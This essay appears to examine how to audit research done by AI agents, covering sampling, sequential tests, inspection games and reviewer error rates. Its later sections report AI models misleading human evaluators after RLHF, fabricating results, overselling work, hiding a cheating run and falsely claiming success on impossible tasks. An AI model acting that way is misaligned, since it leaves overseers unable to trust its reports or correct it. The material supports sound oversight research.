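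Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment recovered $43.6 million, compared with $12.7 million for random choice. But a model trained on the selected returns misestimated the average underpayment by 16.4%. Choosing a tenth of the returns at random cut that error by a factor of more than 2.5 and still recovered $41.3 million. A third method gave riskier returns a higher but known chance of selection and used weights like those above. It recovered $41.5 million with almost no systematic error, though its estimates varied about twice as much as those from a fully random sample.

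Random audits also find faults that the risk score misses. The tax authority uses its random sample to identify new kinds of underreporting and to build the model that selects risky returns. In the research example, auditing 20 outputs at random gives a 56% chance of including at least one of the 40 degraded outputs that the score missed. Auditing 15 risky outputs and five others lowers that chance to 23%. If the company then trained its next risk score only on what those audits found, the new score would probably miss the same faults.

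Bodkin and colleagues also want auditors to choose some cases at random or by stratified sampling across a company's units, and to rely more on signs of risk when failures are rare. If 1% of the work fails, auditors need 230 random audits to have a 90% chance of sampling at least one failure. If they can use signs of risk to identify a group in which 10% of the work fails, 22 random audits within that group are enough.

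Outputs can also differ in importance. In *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023) estimate what fraction of a company's reported money is misstated, so they give large transactions more weight. Auditors can also use an AI system's predictions to pick transactions that are likely to contain errors. If the predictions are bad, the estimate is still valid, but the audit takes longer. A research company could weight its outputs by how many later projects rely on them.

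### Looking at the results as they come in

Auditors see results every week and won't wait 25 months to draw a conclusion. But the 5% limit on false alarms in the calculation above holds only if they test once, after a fixed number of audits. An ordinary test reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing is wrong. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who checks the p-value after every case and stops at the first significant one is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

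They replace the p-value with a running bet. Suppose an auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the claim that she will flag 10% of outputs or fewer. Each flag multiplies her money by 0.135/0.10 = 1.35, and each pass multiplies it by 0.865/0.90 = 0.961. If the true rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.10 × 1.35 + 0.90 × 0.961 = 1, so she can't expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, her money then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units, however many outputs she audits. She can therefore check her total after every audit and raise the alarm whenever it reaches 20.

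At a flag rate of 13.5%, this takes roughly 500 audits on average, so the bet saves few audits when the difference is small. If the flag rate jumps to 30%, it takes about 50. The 5% limit on false alarms also holds through retraining, as long as every version of the model has a flag rate of 10% or less. An alarm then means that at least one version probably exceeded 10%.

*RiLACS* (2021) describes a related method for election audits. Auditors update a range of plausible vote shares with each ballot they draw, and confirm the result once the whole range supports the reported winner. They can keep drawing ballots without exceeding the agreed risk of confirming a wrong result.

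Zhou and colleagues also let the auditor choose what kind of case to examine next, based on what she has found so far. She picks a group, such as experiments that compare two training methods, and draws a case from it at random. She now bets against the claim that every sizeable group meets a set standard. If she wins, she can conclude that at least one of these groups falls short. She still can't estimate the average failure rate, because she has been looking for the worst cases.

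In one test, an automated auditor examined a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers between 58% and 100% of the time across 28 categories, and the auditor learned to concentrate on the categories with low agreement. In simulations, an auditor that already knew where the fault was could finish in 15 to 25 cases, while auditors with fixed plans often passed a faulty system. Zhou and colleagues warn against treating a pass as proof of reliability unless the auditor was good enough to find a failure. The same warning applies to auditors who can't recognise a poorly tuned baseline, however well they choose their cases.

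### How audits deter people

People may do better work because they expect an audit, including work that nobody checks. Inspection games are mathematical models of this, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may gain by breaking the rules. In the simplest version, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies to companies that handle personal data, a person complies only if

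gain < chance of detection × (fine + other losses)

Suppose a human researcher can save a day by leaving out a control experiment. The company audits 2% of outputs, and auditors recognise this kind of fault 10% of the time, so the chance of detection is 0.2%. To deter her, the penalty would have to be equivalent to more than 500 days of work. If the fault were easy to see and auditors recognised it 80% of the time, 63 days would be enough.

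This assumes that the company never penalizes sound work. But auditors also flag 10% of sound outputs. If the company punishes every flag without checking it further, the researcher faces the same risk whether or not she runs the control, so even an enormous penalty gives her no reason to run it.

Repeating an offence makes it more likely that the offender is caught. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an auditor who inspects 8 of 20 controls a year and notices a deficiency 80% of the time. The auditor has a 32% chance of detecting a given deficiency in one year and a 69% chance over three. A researcher with a 0.2% chance of being caught on each bad output has an even chance of being caught at least once after about 350 of them. This matters for diffuse threats, which are spread over many outputs, but most of the harm may be done before the first detection.

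The inspector has incentives too. If everyone behaves well, audits look like a waste of money, and if audits stop, cheating pays again. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, work out the equilibrium, the point at which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone. In their basic model, where an audit always reaches the right verdict, it is

share of good work = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

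audit rate = gain from bad work / penalty when caught

If the auditor gains 10 from a catch and loses 1 per audit and 2 per false alarm, 75% of the work is good. If bad work brings a gain of 1 and a penalty of 10 when caught, the auditor checks 10% of outputs. Doubling the penalty leaves the share of good work at 75%, because the auditor responds by checking only 5% of outputs. Doubling the reward for a catch raises the share to 86%.

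The inspector can escape this by committing to an audit rate in advance, which *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls leadership. A company could commit to 20 audits a month and keep to that number even after a run of good results. If it produced 1,000 outputs a month, this would deter bad work only if the penalty were more than 50 times the gain, even with perfect auditors. Less of the theory covers imperfect auditors. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives the best audit policies for several settings but leaves noisy or partial checks as an open problem.

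### When the penalty is a training update

When a language model does badly in an audit, training changes its weights. Agarwal and colleagues say that a model has an "incentive" to do something only in the sense that training makes the behaviour more likely. The model need not know about the audits or expect a penalty. Announcing the audit rate can change a person's behaviour at once, but it may have no effect on a model until the first audit labels are used in training. However, one update changes all of the model's later work, whereas disciplining one researcher affects the others only if they take notice.

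A company can't fully make up for rare audits by raising penalties. On average, training pushes against bad work in proportion to the audit rate times the penalty, so checking one output in 50 with a penalty 50 times larger gives the same average push as checking everything, but from far fewer examples. In an average month, the auditors correctly flag 0.9 degraded outputs and wrongly flag 1.8 sound ones. Two-thirds of the penalties would therefore fall on sound work, and raising them would also increase the effect of these mistakes.

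Agarwal and colleagues tested their approach on two small language models. The first wrote a program or declined to answer, and the second tried to write a test the program would fail. A controller kept adjusting the rewards for both during training. The share of tasks on which the first model gave a wrong program fell from 62% to 29%, while with fixed rewards it stayed at about 60%. On a separate set of problems, the share was 57%, compared with 84% for a model trained with a simple fixed reward, but the model trained with the controller declined more often and solved fewer problems overall. Each result comes from a single training run. The researchers could also check every program against known tests, which an auditor of a new experiment usually can't do.

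## What a reviewer can find in one research output

How often an auditor recognises a degraded output depends on how closely she looks. She can read the finished paper, go through the code and logs behind it, rerun the analysis, or have someone else repeat the study from scratch. Each of these checks usually takes more work than the one before and can reveal faults that the earlier ones miss.

### From reading the paper to repeating the study

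| Level of audit | Faults it can reveal | Faults that can stay hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading the paper | Contradictions, weak designs, conclusions that go beyond the results | Selective reporting, code that doesn't match the text |
| Reading code and logs | Mismatches between code and text, unreported results, abandoned hypotheses | Bad choices that look reasonable, ideas the agent never had |
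| Rerunning the analysis | Numbers that don't reproduce, gains that are only noise | Flaws in the data or design, which recur in every run |
| Independent replication | Results that depend on one team's code, data or choices | Assumptions that both teams share |

A reader sees only what the writer put in the paper. *(Errors in statistical tests)3* points out, in a discussion of epidemiology, that journal reviewers seldom have the data or the code, so they can't check the most important parts of an analysis. Omissions are especially hard to spot. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2022) quotes a study of preregistered research, in which scientists record their hypotheses in advance. In 52% of the studies, the scientists had left out a hypothesis, and in 57% they had added one. A reader who didn't compare the paper with the registration would have no reason to suspect either. Reviewers also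 overlook gaps in the text. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

If the company keeps its agents' code and logs, an auditor can see much more than a journal reviewer. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, a full log would show the 99 statistical models that each agent fitted but didn't report. An auditor can also check whether the code does what the paper describes. But logs can be very long, and an auditor who doesn't know what to look for may miss the important line.

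Rerunning the analysis shows whether the reported numbers can be reproduced. If the auditor also changes the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, she can check whether a small gain persists. But a rerun repeats any mistake in the code. For example, a script that lets test examples into the training data will inflate the score every time.

In an independent replication, a second team starts from the research question or the paper's description, writes its own code and collects its own data. The team would probably not reproduce the overlap between test and training examples, so its lower score would reveal the problem. The team might still choose the same outdated baseline if everyone in the field considers it standard. A full replication can also cost as much as the original study, so a company can afford it for only a few results.

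Ideas that the agent never proposed are even harder to notice. If an agent tests a weak idea flawlessly, the paper, code, logs and rerun will all look fine. The auditor will see the problem only if she knows of a better idea or asks someone else to work on the question without seeing the agent's answer.

Auditing each output more closely leaves time to audit fewer outputs. Suppose the 20 monthly audits in the running example are two-hour readings, and an audit that also checks the code and logs takes eight hours. The same 40 hours would then cover only five outputs. If the closer audit raises the chance of flagging a hard-to-see error from 10% to 60% and leaves the other rates unchanged, auditors would catch an average of 0.15 hard-to-see errors a month instead of 0.1, but only 0.2 easy ones instead of 0.8.

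The closer check makes an auditor's labels more useful. After it, she is six times as likely to flag an output with a hard-to-see error as a sound one, when before she was equally likely to flag either, so training on her labels can start to favour sound work.

### When the reviewers already know the question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes an unusually thorough audit. The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that human teams had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but had not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was built for. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model usage and additional computing power for each question. The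 human teams then graded the results as conference reviewers.

The personas paper got a 2 and the tabular-data paper a 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The graders objected to hand-picked personality traits and a measure that might be circular. One agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap".

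The researchers could see from the logs how the agents had arrived at such weak papers. The personas agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours evaluating three methods, but it saw some positive results from the first and stopped exploring after about five hours. The tabular-data agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never changed course in the remaining 110 hours before its original deadline. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. The researchers also found five cases in which a helper agent had invented or misrepresented results. The main agent had caught all five, so none reached the final drafts.

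Rerunning the experiments would have added little. The agents supplied code to reproduce their results, and the researchers found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. An auditor could have confirmed the numbers in both papers without learning that the experiments were too small or too artificial to support the conclusions.

The graders had also spent months working on the same questions. They judged that the agents had started well, with hypotheses that resembled the graders' own early ideas, but had given up on good ideas too soon. An auditor who had never worked on these questions might have accepted the failed tests as a good reason to move on.

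The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the researchers who ran the study acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Bias alone is unlikely to explain the low scores, though, because the agents' own AI reviewers also rejected the papers. The study included only two papers, both bad, so it can't show how often such experts would miss a serious flaw or reject sound work.

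### Errors planted in medical papers

Medical journals have planted errors in papers to measure how many of them reviewers find. In a 1998 study, Fiona Godlee of the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, and two colleagues took a paper that the journal was about to publish, introduced eight errors, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two errors. *Peer review*, an editorial by the journal's editor (Smith, 1997), reports that nobody found more than five and that 16% found none. Neither hiding the authors' names from the reviewers nor asking the reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference to the number of errors they found.

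A later, larger trial at the same journal also tested training. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes sending 607 reviewers the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper. On average, they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%.

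After reviewing the first paper, one group attended face-to-face training, another used a self-taught package, and a control group did neither. According to a summary by ASAPbio, which promotes openness in scientific publishing, both trained groups then found significantly more major errors than the control group, but the advantage had disappeared six months later. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection, so the training may have made them harsher as well as more observant.

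Other evidence also suggests that training reviewers helps little. A Cochrane review of ten studies concluded that training "may slightly improve" the ability to detect errors. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found that training had no effect on the quality of their reports, although the results varied widely. In the *BMJ* trial, reviewers spent a little under two hours on a paper whether or not they had been trained. A company that wants better audits would probably gain more from giving its auditors extra time and access to the code than from a short training course.

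These figures give the chance of finding a particular error, but an audit label applies to the whole output. If each reviewer in the 1998 study had had an independent 25% chance of finding each of the eight errors, 90% of them would have found at least one (1 − 0.75^8), and 84% actually did. But if a research output has only one serious flaw, an auditor would miss it about seven times in ten at the rates in these studies.

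Some errors are also much easier to find than others. In the trial by Schroter and colleagues, reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, where the method of assigning patients to treatments skews the comparison. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about a study's context. Adding reviewers who all look for the same well-known fault would therefore increase the share of errors caught by less than the average detection rate suggests.

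Every test paper in these experiments contained planted errors, so the experiments measured sensitivity but not the false-flag rate. Reviewers can check medical trials against well-established rules, but an AI experiment may use a method too new to have such rules. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* reports that auditors also struggled to catch deliberate flaws in AI safety research.

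### When two committees judge the same paper

In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS had two independent committees review the same tenth of submissions to find out how much a verdict depends on who gives it. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the 2014 committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. In 2021 the committees disagreed about 203 of 882, or 23%, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023).

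The 2021 committees accepted an average of 22.7% of the papers. If they had chosen at random, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1% of the papers. Their actual disagreement rate was only about a third lower. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time.

Much of this disagreement has little to do with errors, because conference reviewers also judge novelty and interest. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked senior reviewers about papers on which the committees had split, 48% of the answers described a borderline paper. But sometimes one committee found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work. The organisers rejected four papers for a fatal flaw even though one committee had recommended them. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal.

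Two auditors who check the same outputs can estimate how many faults they miss by comparing their lists. Suppose one finds ten faults, the other finds eight, and four are on both lists. The first auditor found half of the second's faults, which suggests a sensitivity of about 50% and a total of about 20 faults. At NeurIPS in 2021, one committee flagged 23 papers for ethical concerns and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. If every flag was justified, each committee found only about 13% or 14% of the cases. This method works only if the auditors miss faults independently. Faults that neither can recognise appear on neither list, so the estimate will overstate the auditors' sensitivity.

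Cortes and Lawrence divide each reviewer's score into three parts:

score = quality that reviewers agree on + reviewer's general leniency + reviewer's personal opinion of this paper

In the 2014 data, the variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correcting for leniency, about half the variation in scores therefore came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. Averaging several reviews reduces the effect of such opinions.

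Averaging reviews doesn't remove a mistake that all the reviewers make. The model counts whatever reviewers agree on as the paper's quality, including any false belief they share. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that choose papers by the number of references, whose decisions would be perfectly consistent but wrong. If all of a company's auditors overlook badly tuned baselines, a second opinion will make the labels more consistent without lowering the error floor.

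Reviewers seem better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones. Among papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014, those with higher review scores tended to get more citations later, but scores and citations were not significantly related among accepted papers. Citations are a poor measure of whether a result is correct, but the finding is mildly encouraging for audits, which mainly have to identify bad work.

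### Tasks on which experts share the same mistake

Whether auditors' mistakes cancel out depends on the task. Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and experts may disagree, as they often do about what a paper's results imply.

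Fuzzy tasks can be easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though it is hard to write an exact rule for doing so. Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task hard to supervise when human judgement about it is systematically flawed, and they argue that safety research contains many such tasks. Developers can't safely put an advanced model in a position to cause serious harm to see what it does, so they rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and must then judge how much they can infer about the model from the results.

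Even apparently clear-cut work involves judgements like this. An agent that automates tests for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to construct each test and how to interpret the model's response. For example, an auditor can confirm that the code for an honesty test works and still be wrong about whether the test measures honesty.

Suppose five auditors vote on a flawed experiment, and each independently has a 30% chance of passing it. The chance that a majority passes it is 16%, and more auditors would lower it further. Now suppose all five learned from the same papers that a certain test measures honesty, when it actually measures politeness. All five will pass an experiment that relies on that test, and so would fifty auditors with the same training, because this systematic error comes from a belief they share.

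Bowkis and colleagues cite the history of science as evidence that this happens. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. They gave up the idea only after the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Repeated testing can correct such mistakes, but it works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. In safety research, a company might release a dangerous model before anyone discovers that the reassuring results were wrong.

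The aether is an example of an error that experts shared for decades, but it can't be used to estimate how often auditors misjudge an ordinary research report. Measuring that rate requires tasks with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using work that specialists can judge reliably but non-specialists can't, or finished research projects too recent to be in the AI's training data. Researchers could then test which review methods help people reach the right verdict.

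### Unfamiliar mistakes

Reviewers learn from experience where to look for problems. *Peer review*, an article about radiology research, describes how they gradually build a "mental library" of the ways studies fail. A library built from human mistakes may be less useful for reviewing work by AI agents, which Bowkis and colleagues expect to fail in different ways.

One of their examples is an agent that tests a model for scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal, and names the file "scheming_test.py". If the model can see the file name, it can tell what the test is about, and its good behaviour is only weak evidence that it doesn't scheme. A human researcher would be unlikely to choose such a name. Language models can also recognise a text's author from subtle clues, so the wording of a test might reveal its purpose in ways that no human reviewer would think to check. Either problem might be easy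 to fix once someone notices it.

The two agent-written NeurIPS papers give only weak support to this idea. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre", but most of the faults he and Nguyen described would be familiar from human work. Students also choose convenient examples and draw sweeping conclusions from a few failures. The graders could report only the mistakes they recognised, though, so their reviews don't measure how many unfamiliar ones they missed.

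### More papers than reviewers can read

Reading all 1,000 monthly outputs in the running example, at two hours each, would take 2,000 hours, or the full-time work of more than 12 people. Bowkis and colleagues expect that pressure to review large amounts of AI research quickly will cause reviewers to miss more errors. There was a hint of this at NeurIPS in 2014, when reviews submitted after the deadline were shorter and more generous, and reviewers were less confident in them.

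Annual submissions to NeurIPS increased more than fivefold between the two experiments, yet Beygelzimer and colleagues found no evidence that decisions had become less consistent. But NeurIPS had also expanded its reviewer pool, to more than 8,000 in 2021. A company can start more agents in an afternoon but may need months to find more people who can judge their work.

AI reviewers could do some of the reading. The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* could send drafts to a reviewing agent that saw only the finished paper, and to three outside reviewing tools. The reviewing agent never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. It also raised many of the human graders' main objections, including those about the hand-picked traits and the conclusion drawn from too few failures.

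However, the reviewing agent listed these serious problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents writing the papers gave both kinds similar weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of designing better experiments. The reviewing agent was also too lenient, mostly returning a "weak reject" for papers that the human graders firmly rejected. One of the outside tools recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports.

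An AI reviewer may therefore be useful for listing possible faults, as long as a human expert decides which ones matter. It is less clear whether it can tell sound research from degraded research. The researchers acknowledge that a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate, because both papers deserved rejection. A proper test would also measure how often the AI reviewer rejects sound papers.

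## Outputs that win approval without being correct

When an auditor's verdict is used as a training reward, an error she misses does more harm than it would if the verdict were only advice to a colleague, because the model becomes more likely to make that kind of error again. Over many rounds, training can therefore leave the error floor in place or even raise it. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone, because training strengthens whatever habits produced the flawed reports that passed.

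### How training changes the mix of errors

In the running example, suppose an output earns a reward of 1 if the auditor passes it and 0 if she flags it. Sound outputs earn 0.9 on average, because the auditor wrongly flags a tenth of them. Outputs with easy-to-see errors earn 0.2. Outputs with hard-to-see errors earn 0.9, the same as sound ones.

Training therefore strongly discourages obvious errors, but it rewards hiding them as much as correcting them. An agent whose table contradicts its text could rerun the experiment or leave out the table. Either change raises the average reward from 0.2 to 0.9, and leaving out the table takes far less work.

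Suppose training cuts the number of outputs with easy-to-see errors from 50 to 5, while the number with hard-to-see errors grows from 50 to 75. The table shows what would happen if auditors checked all 1,000 outputs.

| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs with easy-to-see errors | 50 | 5 |
| Outputs with hard-to-see errors | 50 | 75 |
| All degraded outputs | 100 | 80 |
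| Degraded outputs that auditors catch | 45 | 11.5 |
| Sensitivity | 45% | 14% |
| Sound outputs that auditors wrongly flag | 90 | 92 |

The audit catches 74% fewer degraded outputs after training, but the number of degraded outputs falls by only 20%. Anyone who judged the model by its audit record would think training had solved about three-quarters of the problem.

The formula that corrects for auditors' mistakes makes the results look even better if the company keeps using the old sensitivity. Auditors now flag 10.35% of outputs instead of 13.5%, so the formula yields (10.35 − 10) / (45 − 10) = 1%, although 8% of outputs are degraded. The auditors work exactly as before, but their sensitivity has dropped because most of the remaining errors are of the kind they miss. The company would have to measure sensitivity again after each round of training, using outputs from the new model that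 it has assessed in some other way.

An error count can also hide an increase in harm. The next person to use a result often notices an obvious error, but a hidden one may mislead several later projects. If a hidden error does h times as much harm as an obvious one, training changes total harm from 50 + 50h to 5 + 75h, which is an increase when h is above 1.8.

The rise from 50 to 75 is an assumption. If training made every kind of passing output more common in proportion, about 43 of the 45 outputs that lost their easy-to-see errors would become sound and only 2 would gain hidden errors. The total would then be about 57 degraded outputs instead of 80. Hidden errors increase faster than this if they take less work than sound research or pass more often. A report that lists its own weaknesses gives the auditor something to flag, so a report that leaves them out may well pass more easily. But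 a model that learns to check its tables may also become more careful in general and make fewer hidden errors.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that pressure to win approval could make errors harder to spot over time. They think AI-written safety research that has passed human review could end up containing more errors than comparable human research. People currently choose most of the metrics that agents try to improve, but Bowkis and colleagues worry that once agents design metrics too, a flaw that reviewers miss will carry over to every later project that relies on the flawed metric.

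### Why effort moves to what is measured

Economists have encountered this problem in bonus schemes. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom discuss proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill pupils for the test and neglect to encourage curiosity and creative thinking, which the test doesn't measure.

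In the simplest version of their model, a worker divides her effort between two tasks, and her employer can measure only the first. The best bonus for each unit of measured output is

bonus = (B1 − B2 × C12/C22) / (1 + rσ² × (C11 − C12²/C22))

B1 and B2 are how much the employer gains from a little more effort on each task. C11 and C22 measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and C12 measures how much effort on one task adds to the burden of the other. Finally, r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is the amount of noise in the measurement.

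The familiar reason for small bonuses, that noisy measurements make pay risky, is in the formula's denominator. The new reason is in the numerator. Suppose there is no noise and both tasks are worth 1. If the tasks don't compete for effort, the best bonus is 1. If they do, and C12/C22 is 0.8, it falls to 0.2. If the unmeasured task is also worth 2 instead of 1, the best bonus is −0.6, so the employer should discourage the measured task.

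Holmström and Milgrom also consider a worker who willingly puts in a full week for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how she divides her time between a measured task and an unmeasured one. She will split it however her employer asks. But even a tiny bonus for the measured task gives her a reason to spend the whole week on it. If the employer can't do without the unmeasured task, a fixed salary is better than any bonus.

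A research agent faces a similar trade-off when it has limited steps or text. Steps it uses to make a report consistent can't be used to tune the rival method. The comparison is loose because training involves no contract for the model to evaluate. The worry is misplaced if care on one task makes care on the other easier. In the formula, C12 is then negative and the best bonus is larger than it would otherwise be. Only experiments can show whether training research agents on visible quality also improves hidden quality.

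### An experiment with real evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment on two tasks with known answers. They had people evaluate a model's answers from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward imitates people's judgements. The evaluators were not told which version had produced which answer.

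In the reading task, the model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers. It chose one and wrote an argument for it. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

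The researchers tried two rewards for the reading task. One imitated the verdicts of people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit, and the other imitated votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human judgements to imitate, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 tests per program, all simple.

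| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the correctness of the models' answers in any of the three cases. The last column covers questions that both versions got wrong, and its figures imply that the evaluators' sensitivity on programs fell from 70% to 52%. With the first reading reward, evaluators did worse than chance.

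The wrong programs changed much as the running example assumes. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, some wrong programs passed all three to five of an evaluator's tests, although training had never used those tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the earlier version, which evaluators could see was faulty, had passed 58.3%. The trained model's programs were also harder to read. On the reading task, the trained model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they hadn't become careless.

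Models trained on true correctness instead of apparent correctness gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

The sizes of these effects may not carry over to research audits. The models had about 7 billion parameters and are several generations old, and the evaluators had minutes, whereas an auditor may have hours or days. A reward based on two simple tests is also much cruder than an expert's verdict. The programming result comes from ten students and barely meets the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049), though both reading results are much clearer.

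A detector that reliably recognised a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did little better than guessing on the models in this experiment. A company that tests its audit tools only on deliberate flaws could therefore overestimate how well they work on flaws that ordinary training produces.

### Overselling by newer models

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes similar behaviour in far more capable models. He reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. They did this mostly on large, difficult tasks whose results a program couldn't easily check.

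Greenblatt once had agents build a set of questions meant to require several steps of reasoning each, but the questions revealed the answer to one of the steps. When he asked to see some of the data, the agent showed him a neat sample and mentioned no problem. When he asked whether there were any issues, it identified the flaw at once. In another case, he asked a model to combine several attempts at raising a score. One attempt used blatant cheating, which made it look much better than the rest. The model didn't point this out, so Greenblatt wasted time having it tune a combination that included the cheat.

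He also used separate AI reviewers. They helped, but an agent's account of its own work sometimes misled them. Their ratings could be a poor measure of real progress, because runs in which agents cheated got less done but looked better. A company that trained on such ratings would directly reward cheating.

Greenblatt suspects that the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. He doesn't think the models are deliberately sabotaging anything, and he says it is often unclear how much of the trouble is due to a lack of ability. His account is one user's experience, mostly on tasks near the limit of what the models can do, and he had no version of the same model without that training to compare. It fits the explanation that Wen and colleagues tested but can't confirm it.

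The testing organisation Apollo Research gave a near-final version of GPT-5.5 a single programming task that had no solution, and the model falsely reported success in 29% of samples. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's safety tests, gives rates of 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex on the same task, so GPT-5.5 made false claims about three to four times as often. It showed no deception on Apollo's other tests for covert behaviour.

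OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 take the next step in recorded internal coding sessions. It misbehaved slightly more than GPT-5.4, for example by acting as though existing work was its own, but nearly all the problems were minor. Ordinary coding seems to produce far less serious trouble than the impossible task.

According to Anthropic's system card, Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both cheated 45% of the time on the company's impossible programming tasks. An instruction not to cheat lowered the rate to 12.5% for Opus 4.7, but only to 37.5% for Opus 4.6. Clear instructions can evidently prevent much of this cheating in some models, at least when the person writing them knows what kind of cheating to rule out.

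The technology news site The Decoder reports that Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as having low rates of deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In July 2026, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on an automated audit of behaviour, and said that monitoring of its internal use had found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Greenblatt's complaints could still be accurate. A model can oversell its work without sandbagging, and he points out that companies work to improve the measures they report. He also notes that the trouble appears near the limit of a model's abilities. That limit moves with every new model, so a fixed set of tests can show progress while users who push each model to its limit see little change.

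He thought there was about a 70% chance that the specific behaviour he saw would be much rarer within a year. But he thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work is not much easier than doing it.

Developers can more easily correct for a feature that wins undeserved approval when they know what it is. OpenAI found that longer answers can score better on its tests of medical advice without being more useful, so it now deducts points for length. On the test for clinicians, GPT-5.5 scored 5.3 points higher than GPT-5.4 before the deduction and 3.7 points higher after it, so about 30% of the apparent improvement came from longer answers.

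### Audits kept out of training

A company can keep the results of some audits out of training and use them to check whether a model has merely adapted to particular auditors or to the reports they checked. But these held-out audits don't expose errors that all the auditors miss. If the held-out auditors use the same methods as the others, their catches will also fall by 74%. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training never used the evaluators' verdicts, but the evaluators still accepted more wrong answers afterwards. The researchers warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs can be misled in the same way.

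Held-out audits therefore need a better method as well as separate labels. The eight-hour check of code and logs raises the chance of catching a hard-to-see error to 60%. If auditors applied it to every output, they would catch 70 of the 100 degraded outputs before training and 49 of the 80 after it. The measured fall would be 30%, much closer to the true 20%. A growing gap between the results of quick and thorough audits would be a warning that the model is learning to pass the quick ones.

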